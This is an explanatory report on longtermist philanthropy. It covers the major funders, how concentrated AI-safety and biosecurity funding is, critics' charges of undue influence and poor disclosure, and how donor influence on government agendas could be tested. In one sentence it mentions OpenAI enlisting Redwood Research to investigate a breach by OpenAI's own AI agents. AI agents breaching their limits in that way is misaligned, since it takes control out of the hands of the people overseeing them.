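# Longtermist philanthropy and government priorities on catastrophic risk: the criticisms and the replies

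## The funders, the advocates and the charges against them

Longtermist philanthropy is charitable giving meant to protect humanity's long-run future, chiefly by lowering the risk of a global catastrophe. A handful of donors have supplied much of the money. Part of it pays for advocates who use research, briefings, fellowships and lobbying to ask governments to prepare for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI systems. Critics say this lets a few rich people shape which risks governments take up, without full disclosure or a democratic mandate. Funders and advocates dispute both the factual claims and the principle behind this criticism.

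The dispute is mainly about agenda-setting, or influence over which problems a government considers rather than what it decides about them. For example, a minister may put AI on the cabinet's agenda after a briefing from a donor-funded think tank and still reject all the think tank's proposals.

### The ideas behind the money

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that this is the most important one. Supporters argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them if humanity survives, and that choices made today could determine whether they live and how well.

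Most longtermist funding comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists originally asked how many lives a dollar could save. Many later turned to the dangers of AI, and a good number now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A 2024 survey that Forlini cites put the average age in the movement at 32.4 and found that 75% of members were white and 68.8% were male.

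A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do serious harm worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. People don't have to be longtermists to worry about these risks, because a global pandemic would kill people who are alive today. An official can support a stockpile of respirators without having any view about the far future.

### The main funders and how their money moves

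Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. They have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff. A separate organization looks for projects, investigates them and recommends grants.

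That organization was Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The main reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), was that it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and now wanted other donors too. The old name, which dated from 2014, also referred to an unusual level of transparency. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice the organization says "didn't scale well".

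The organization also changed its structure when it took the new name. Each internal programme became a fund that outside donors can join. Each fund has its own page listing the contributors who agree to be named, and shows its own featured grants, whereas the organization used to keep one central database. InfluenceWatch, a conservative research group's website that profiles nonprofits, reports that Tuna had formed another body, Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024, and that the announcement did not mention it.

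Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to the press release announcing its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Over $1 billion of that came in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). These sums cover much more than catastrophic risk, including malaria vaccines, campaigns to build more housing, and better conditions for farm animals. Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015, and its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

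The staff look for causes that are "important, neglected, and tractable". A donor who seeks out neglected fields, which have few other funders, will tend to become a large funder in them.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues financed the FTX Future Fund, a second large source of longtermist funding. It opened in February 2022 and ended that November, when FTX collapsed.

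Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, is a third. In 2020 he pledged to give each year, for five years, at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported grants of $51 million. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds but leaves the final word to the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the method, which runs roughly as follows:

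- An applicant asks for a "speculation grant", a quick early payment. Approval guarantees a place in the main round.
- Evaluators called recommenders each enter a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they expect from each additional dollar. They discuss the applications and adjust the curves.
- Tallinn enters curves of his own, which express how far he wants to defer to each recommender.
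- Software simulates many ways of dividing the money between the recommenders and produces a sum for each applicant. Tallinn can then make final changes.

Twelve people served as recommenders in 2025, three of them anonymously, and the round produced recommendations worth $34.33 million. Some of that is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the recommendations by subject and found 86% for AI and 7% for biosecurity. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, again with Tallinn as the funder.

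Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors. It offers tailored recommendations to those who give over $1 million a year, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, and concentrates on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. In 2025 it directed over $50 million, and its AI team's priorities included policy advocacy in the United States. Only a small part of the money went through its public fund, to which 2,171 people gave $1.5 million. Donors of more than $100,000 can join private funds. Longview sends reports on these funds only to their donors, so that the funds can support riskier or confidential projects.

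Founders Pledge works with entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of what they earn when they sell their companies. Catastrophic risk is one of several causes it supports. *Founders Pledge Inc*, a list compiled by the grants-data site Kindora, shows 2025 grants of $1 million to the RAND Corporation and about $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety, compared with $8.9 million to DEPLOY/US, a climate policy group.

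These funders also fund one another and make grants through one another. Kindora lists $562,000 from Founders Pledge to Longview's American arm. Carnegie Corporation reports that the two are founding members of a consortium on nuclear risk, along with a funder called PAX sapiens. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million.

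Pass-through funding, in which money reaches an advocate through an intermediary, can hide the original donor, but it does not always do so. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $565,000 of Tallinn's money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with Founders Pledge as the charity that receives the payment. The published list names Tallinn, the think tank and Founders Pledge, but someone who saw only the name on the transfer would think Founders Pledge was the donor.

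### Who receives the money

Some recipients have closer contact with officials than others. The sums below are the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025 unless another source is named, and several include matching pledges.

Think tanks are the most familiar kind. They include RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center ($1.02 million), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000), which is on the American right. Their staff write reports, answer government consultations, testify to committees and brief officials in private. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ($400,000) does similar work around the United Nations in Geneva.

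University centres, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000), work more slowly. Their researchers publish, sit on advisory panels and teach students who may later enter government.

Fellowship programmes train people or place them in jobs. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) trains researchers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a student side project, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes. Other programmes put people directly into government offices, and the best known of these is the Horizon fellowship in Washington. Nuclear policy has fellowships too. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* says that Longview's nuclear fund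 supports them, along with efforts to inform policymakers about subjects such as unauthorised launches.

Parliamentary secretariats exist mainly in Britain. Members of both Houses at Westminster can form informal cross-party groups on a subject, and an outside body may run a group's office, arranging meetings, inviting speakers and drafting briefings. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations worked this way.

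American tax law limits how much an ordinary charity may lobby legislators for particular laws, so a charity that wants to do more usually sets up a sister organization with a different tax status. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund, and Tallinn's recommenders proposed $289,000 for the charity and $772,000 for the Action Fund. They also proposed $516,000 for Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, and $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls and takes them to lawmakers and the press.

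Some recipients reach officials only through writing that officials read. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000) supports reporters. Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 for a website on AI risk scenarios whose intended readers include policymakers. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, runs the site.

American charities may not support candidates for office. Individuals and political committees do that, and AI safety money has lately gone there as well.

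### The five charges

Critics rarely separate their complaints, but there are five of them:

- Concentration: so few donors pay for work on catastrophic risk that their judgement takes the place of a whole field's.
- Undue influence: donor money has changed which risks governments take up, and by more than the quality of the arguments would explain.
- Poor disclosure: officials and the public often cannot tell who pays for the advice they are hearing.
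- Dependence on donors: an advocate that would fail without one funder cannot safely publish conclusions that the funder dislikes.
- Lack of democratic legitimacy: citizens have a claim to an equal say over public priorities, and nobody elected the donors.

Crozier (2026), in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objects that the public does not know who backs certain groups and that these groups are less independent than they appear. Another version of the dependence charge concerns Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate a breach by OpenAI's own AI agents. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that if such grants come increasingly from AI fortunes, outside scrutiny of AI companies will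 rise and fall with their share prices.

The legitimacy charge is older than longtermism and applies to large donors of every kind. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, describe concentrated private wealth as "accountable to almost no one", and estimate that American taxpayers subsidize up to 73 cents of each dollar the very rich give to charity. They also state that their employer, the Institute for Policy Studies, receives grants from the Wallace Global Fund.

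That statement addresses disclosure, but not whether the institute depends too heavily on the Wallace Global Fund to risk offending it, or whether the institute's work has influenced any government. Tallinn could likewise disclose every grant and still dominate a field. Conversely, a donor who hid behind intermediaries might have no influence at all, because no official read the papers they funded.

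Concentration of funding is also distinct from influence over policy. One foundation could fund an entire subject that ministers ignore, while a dozen donors with modest shares could together reshape a national risk strategy. Donors can also have influence without anyone bending to their wishes. If a donor chooses, from a range of sincere experts, to fund those who already fear AI most, officials will hear different advice even though no expert has changed their mind. Proving that each grantee is honest does not rule out this selection effect. Finally, a critic may object on grounds of legitimacy alone, holding that private donors should not set public priorities even when they do so openly and are right about the risk.

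The charges require different kinds of evidence. Grant records can settle most questions about concentration, and published accounts and registers can settle many questions about disclosure. To show influence, a critic has to say what a government would have done without the money. To show dependence, a critic needs budgets and cases in which a grantee went against its funder. Legitimacy is largely a question of political philosophy.

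### Chronology

- 2014: Open Philanthropy takes its name.
- 2015: It begins to fund AI safety.
- June 2017: It separates from GiveWell.
- 2020: Tallinn makes his five-year pledge.
- February 2022: The FTX Future Fund opens. It ends in November.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of leading AI companies sign it.
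- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicts that new AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. In the same month officials of the Trump administration attack effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".
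- October 2026: AI safety groups and individual donors have spent $48 million on races in both parties during the election cycle, according to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Leading the Future, a political committee that opponents of AI regulation had launched with more than $100 million, reports no new donations for the quarter, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, note.
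- Autumn 2026: Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall That Has Nonprofits*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organizations in the world.

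## How concentrated the funding is

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public tally. Its share is likely to fall to about 54% in 2026, because other donors' giving is growing even faster. Nuclear risk seems to have no comparable tally. In biosecurity, the largest longtermist funders supply either a few per cent of the money or most of it, depending on what counts as biosecurity.

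### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share, but it doesn't reflect how the other funders compare. Economists who study markets often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, which here is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share. Squaring gives large funders extra weight, so a 60% share adds 3,600 points while a 10% share adds 100. A field with a single funder scores 10,000, the maximum. A field with two equal funders scores 5,000, and one with ten equal funders scores 1,000.

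Suppose four funders have shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, so the index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. The 20% funder then goes bankrupt, while the other three give the same amounts as before. The total falls by a fifth, so their shares become 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and the index rises to about 5,940.

The index doesn't reflect total funding, so it is the same for a field with $1 million as for one with $1 billion if the funders' shares of the total match. It also treats every funder as separate, even if two of them follow the same adviser or own stock in the same company.

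### AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each of thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, is one of the thirteen. It describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The shares and index values below come from the bulletin's dollar figures.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
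| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1,000M | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | 11% |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | 5% | $100M | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation (British nonprofit) | no figure | – | $100M | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | 3% |
| Seven others | $32M | 6% | $138M | 7% |
| Total | $566M | | $1,852M | |
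| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | about 5,400 | | about 3,300 | |

Coefficient's 2025 figure combines its AI fund ($324 million) with its fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million), so some of the money may have little to do with AI. Without the second fund, Coefficient's share drops to 67%. But its public database is incomplete. A $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, was still missing more than three months after Coefficient announced it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than the database shows for the whole AI fund.

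The 2026 figures are less certain. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety as well as biological and cyber defences. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million and Longview gives $75 million, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index would be about 4,100. Concentration would still fall from 2025, but by less.

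Manifund's count leaves out most small donors. Its separate grants database, Trace, covers more than 800 funders, though many of them gave in earlier years. If unlisted donors gave another $200 million in 2025, a figure invented for illustration, Coefficient's share would be 53% instead of 72%. The missing sums may be large. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to climate work, at $9 billion to $15 billion, as to AI safety. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, or 22% to 37% of the implied total, not counting policy grants. The twenty-to-one ratio is too rough to overturn Manifund's count, but the 72% may well be too high.

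Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that Manifund lists as a funder, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 to spend over three years. In a more important case, Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, with Moskovitz paying $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. Moskovitz is also putting about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a similar method. If nearly all of Coefficient's AI money comes from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple account for about 56% of the 2026 total, slightly more than Coefficient's own share.

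Grant decisions are somewhat less concentrated than the funding. Twelve recommenders evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and about 40 other people can approve speculation grants from individual budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. Inside Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But that staff member still works within Coefficient's strategy, and most of the money comes from one couple.

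A field can also gain funders while individual organizations still depend on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient, for the commitments the safety research nonprofit secured in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the record of a Coefficient grant to FAR.AI from September 2025, worth $28.7 million over three years. If the announced total includes that grant, most of the money came from Coefficient.

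Manifund's tally covers philanthropy, so it leaves out the substantial sums that governments spend on research and AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. Including such spending would reduce Coefficient's share of safety research funding. Its share of funding for outside advocacy might change very little, because company safety laboratories don't write briefings for think tanks.

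### Biosecurity, nuclear risk and general policy

Biosecurity funding is very different, because governments and health foundations funded the field before effective altruists did. Rough estimates that Open Philanthropy commissioned in about 2024 put philanthropic spending at around $1 billion a year, compared with up to $100 billion from governments. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each spent more than $300 million, while effective altruist funders supplied about 4% of the philanthropic total. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and by more under a different definition of biosecurity.

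Most of that $1 billion goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause disease. Far less goes to work aimed at the worst pandemics, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or developing germicidal lighting and better protective equipment. The same estimates suggest that effective altruist funders supply more than 80% of the philanthropic money in this narrower field. A critic who cites 80% and a funder who cites 4% can both be right because they are using different denominators. It is hard to say which denominator is better, since a vaccine programme for ordinary outbreaks also helps against an engineered one.

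Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The latest figure is still much less than the health foundations spend, but much more than the budget of an organization that advises governments on engineered pandemics.

The available figures show that money for nuclear risk is scarce, but not who supplies most of it. Longview and Founders Pledge's consortium awarded $5.4 million in its first round, or about $11,000 for every application it received. A donor giving a few million dollars a year could therefore quickly become important in nuclear policy, and could do damage by leaving.

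Funding for advocacy on global catastrophes in general is hard to count because funders file it under other headings. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $2.32 million for Global Shield, which campaigns on all kinds of catastrophic risk, but classifies the grant under advanced AI. A total of the AI grants will therefore include this money, and a search for grants on general catastrophic-risk policy may find none.

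### Advocacy and research

The charge that donors shape government priorities depends more on who pays for advocacy than on who pays for research, but the public tallies and grant lists don't separate the two. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $3.6 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity list includes $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-warning project, and $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which makes recommendations to the American government.

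Sorting each grant by hand would help only partly, because research and policy work can overlap. RAND, for example, studies how to protect AI models from theft and also briefs officials. A fellowship may train a researcher who takes a government job two years later.

Most of the largest sums go to research. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Advocacy groups are usually cheaper to run, so a medium-sized donor can matter more to them than the table above suggests. Tallinn is providing about 2% of the expected 2026 total, but his stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so he may supply a much larger share of the money for groups that campaign for such measures. Checking this would require each group's accounts.

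### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest evidence of what concentration can do. It opened in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. That is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024. However, the Future Fund also supported work outside AI. One of its best-known grants was $10 million for HelixNano, a start-up working on a COVID vaccine.

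Funders often pay awards in instalments, so grantees hire staff and sign leases based on money they have been promised but have not yet received.

On 10 November 2022 the whole Future Fund team resigned. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). Their post, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022), also warned that the fund probably could not honour grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

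Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised, while others had received it and might have to return it. The American Bankruptcy Institute summarized a Reuters report that found both groups at leading universities, including researchers who tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

The second problem arises from bankruptcy law. When an American company goes bankrupt, whoever manages its estate can sue to recover certain payments the company made beforehand, including gifts, and share the proceeds among creditors. This is called a clawback, and a recipient can face a claim without having done anything wrong. If a charity has already spent the grant on salaries, it has to find the money elsewhere or negotiate. Even a claim that never reaches court can force it to hold back cash.

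Another Bankman-Fried funder, the family foundation Building a Stronger Future, had promised the investigative news organization ProPublica further payments in April 2023 and April 2024, but put them on hold while it assessed its finances. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other resources. A small policy group with one large grant would have found it harder to continue.

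There seems to be no reliable total for what policy groups lost. As in the invented example above, Open Philanthropy's share must have risen when the second-largest funder disappeared, unless other donors filled the gap. Groups that had added the Future Fund as a second donor, which would normally make them safer, had only one donor again and perhaps a debt as well.

The collapse made grantees more careful. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Charities can avoid that reliance only if other funders exist.

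### The funders' replies

In October 2025, while still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been funding some of that research.

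The main defence of concentrated funding is that the field was neglected. Open Philanthropy made the same argument about biosecurity, where it saw "relatively little philanthropic support". On this view, one funder had a high share in the early years because others stayed away, and it could reduce that share only by giving less or persuading someone else to give. Cutting a $10 million grant to $5 million would reduce measured concentration but leave the grantee worse off.

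This defence is a good answer to the suggestion that Coefficient pushed other funders out. It is a weaker answer to critics who worry about what a dominant funder can do, since its power is the same however it became dominant. If the defence is right, Coefficient's share should fall as the field matures. The drop from 72% to 54% fits that prediction, although it covers a single year and relies on estimates. Coefficient's own AI giving more than doubled over the same period, so the drop came from new funders rather than from Coefficient holding back.

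Funders also point to their efforts to find other donors. Coefficient said in 2025 that it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and that it had sometimes matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. It believed that outside donors could find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best ones, partly because Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as grants to certain conservative groups that work on AI policy.

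Coefficient argues that a policy group's donors affect how officials receive it, whereas a malaria charity can use any donor's money equally well. A conservative think tank benefits from recognizably conservative funders, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from one source, so each outside dollar can make room for about one more from Good Ventures. GiveWell has a formal rule that Coefficient and Good Ventures together may cover no more than 20% of its operating expenses.

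These efforts add less independence than the number of donors suggests. If Coefficient advises ten donors and they all follow its recommendations, the index improves while the grants still reflect one organization's judgement. And much of the outside money has gone to other causes. Coefficient told the AI publication Transformer, for the article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in recent years for global health and wellbeing. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

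The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that made grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, partly because some kinds of grants, including those for policy-related work, caused institutional friction. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published no grants by November. The Navigation Fund, another smaller funder, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialized.

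### New money and its ties to AI companies

Some of the newcomers have no obvious connection to the leading AI companies. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses contributions from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million, which his foundation will spend over three to seven years.

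The largest new sums come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026, and appoints the company's board. Its wealth therefore rises and falls with the value of the company whose products it is helping to make safe. This one foundation could account for over $100 million of this year's growth in AI safety philanthropy.

Funding from Anthropic, its co-founders and its staff could be larger still. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the shares its co-founders have promised to give away are worth about $112 billion, and the 5% of its shares that Anthropic plans to put into a public benefit fund are worth about $75 billion. Olson reports that roughly half of its staff take part in its donation-matching scheme, and that early employees could have each share they gave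 matched three to one.

Little of this money has reached advocates yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will go to other causes, including global health and animal welfare. Anthropic says that its benefit fund will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but that restriction doesn't cover personal donations by founders and employees. Several Anthropic staff have signed a 10% pledge, which is not legally binding.

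The comparison with FTX is partly misleading. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, argues that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole industry crashed. Grantees could still lose funding they were expecting if a fall in share prices led several donors to cut their giving in the same month. An index that counts those donors separately would not reflect this risk.

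Coefficient has tried to avoid profiting from the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity businesses, they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the organization to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

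Grantees will also have to choose whether to take money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts none from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, takes money from large AI laboratories, though Coefficient remains a major donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. Refusing money from AI companies protects a group from one conflict of interest, but it leaves fewer large donors to ask, and Coefficient is still the biggest of them.

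## What would show that donors shape government priorities

A critic who says that donors have shaped government priorities has to support the claim that those priorities would have been different without the donors, however concentrated the funding is. The most thorough statistical evidence on charitable money and official decisions concerns American corporations, and only part of it applies to longtermist donors. A more direct test is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Advocates with probable ties to longtermist funding lobbied for it, but nobody has documented that Congress would have acted differently without them.

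### What the counterfactual claim means

A government's priorities appear in its national risk assessment, its laws and hearings, its budgets, and the time its officials spend on each subject. A donor might affect only one of these. For example, a new risk can enter an official assessment but never receive any money.

Any test of donor influence also depends on what "without the donor" means. If Good Ventures had never given to AI safety, another donor might have stepped in, or the same researchers might have made the same arguments from university jobs. A critic of concentration may instead be imagining a field that receives the same amount of money from fifty donors who disagree with one another. Money can make a large difference even when the donor's identity makes very little, if any funder of the field would have paid for similar briefings.

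A pandemic and a well-funded campaign might each be enough to make a government write a pandemic plan. The government would then have written a plan even without the campaign, so by the simple test the donor made no difference, even if grantees wrote half of it. A better test in such cases is whether the campaign made the plan come sooner, or led it to cover engineered viruses that officials would otherwise have left out.

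Showing undue influence also requires comparing the arguments donors backed with arguments of similar quality that had no rich backer. If officials took up the unbacked arguments just as readily, the money made little difference. If officials ignored them, the money determined which arguments officials considered, though those arguments may still have been good.

### How issues reach the agenda

"Two Faces of Power" (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, explains why influence over government priorities is hard to observe. It criticized political scientists who measured power by looking at who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power when they keep a dispute from arising, for example by reinforcing values and procedures that confine debate to safe subjects. A researcher who counts votes will miss this use of power because the issue never reaches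 a vote.

Critics mostly accuse longtermist donors of adding subjects to the government's agenda. But officials have limited time, so a new subject can displace an old one. To show displacement, a critic would have to name an issue that officials had been working on and trace how they dropped it when they took up the donor's issue. Pointing to a worthy problem that governments neglect isn't enough, since they neglect most problems whether or not donors are involved.

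John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent processes. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, including elections and changes in the public mood. An issue has its best chance when a recognized problem, a finished proposal and favourable politics come together. Kingdon called this a policy window, which may soon close. His "policy entrepreneurs" are people who invest time and money in the hope of attaching their proposal to a problem when a window opens.

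Donors can pay specialists to have a proposal ready, though they can't control when a pandemic happens and a charity can't support candidates. On Kingdon's account, a grant may therefore have its main effect years later, when a crisis leads officials to look for ideas. A researcher who studied only the last few months before a law passed would attribute it entirely to the crisis.

### Four routes from a grant to a government's priorities

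A donor can change what officials hear by choosing whom to fund. To test for this selection effect, a researcher could compare applicants who received grants with similar applicants who did not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method would suit this test, because its software calculates a sum for each applicant. The researcher could take groups that narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant and count their meetings with officials, citations in government documents and invitations to testify over the next two years. If the winners had more of these than the losers, and held different views, the donor's choices changed the advice that reached government. A list of grantees who all agree with their donor is much weaker evidence, because experts in a field may agree anyway.

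A donor can also change what recipients say. Showing this requires a record of the recipient's position before the grant, and preferably a similar group that received nothing. Internal messages would be more direct evidence. Many longtermist grantees have no earlier position to compare, because donors helped to found them. For example, Founders Pledge reports that six of its members and its catastrophic risk fund supported the creation of Global Shield.

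Some donors fund people who go on to work in government or advise it, and the dispute over RAND and the 2023 American executive order on AI is about this kind of funding. Researchers can usually find out who held which job and when, but it is harder to show that someone else in the same job would have chosen differently. If a fellowship programme had more requests from government offices than fellows, a researcher could test this by comparing the offices that got a fellow with those that asked and were turned down.

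The remaining route, helping officials with work they already wanted to do, is the easiest to overlook because nobody changes their mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006) give an account of it in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They started from the observation that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. The evidence for vote-buying was also thin. One careful study they reviewed estimated that farm groups had won votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by just $180, and Hall and Deardorff remarked that at such a price legislators were practically giving their votes away.

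Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying works mainly by giving legislators labour and information. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff. A lobbyist concentrates on a few issues and can supply research, draft an amendment or find out how other members are likely to vote. Hall and Deardorff model this the way economists model a household's spending. The legislator has a limited budget of effort, which she divides between progress on the lobbyist's issue and progress on everything else, choosing the combination she likes best. The lobbyist's help lets her achieve more with that effort without changing her preferences.

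Some invented numbers illustrate the model. A senator's office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 10 of them on catastrophic risk. An advocate then gives the senator a finished speech that would have taken her staff five hours to write, so she now has the equivalent of 105 hours. If she divides them in the same proportions as before, catastrophic risk gets 10.5 hours' worth of work and other subjects get 94.5. Subjects the advocate doesn't care about have therefore received 4.5 of the five extra hours.

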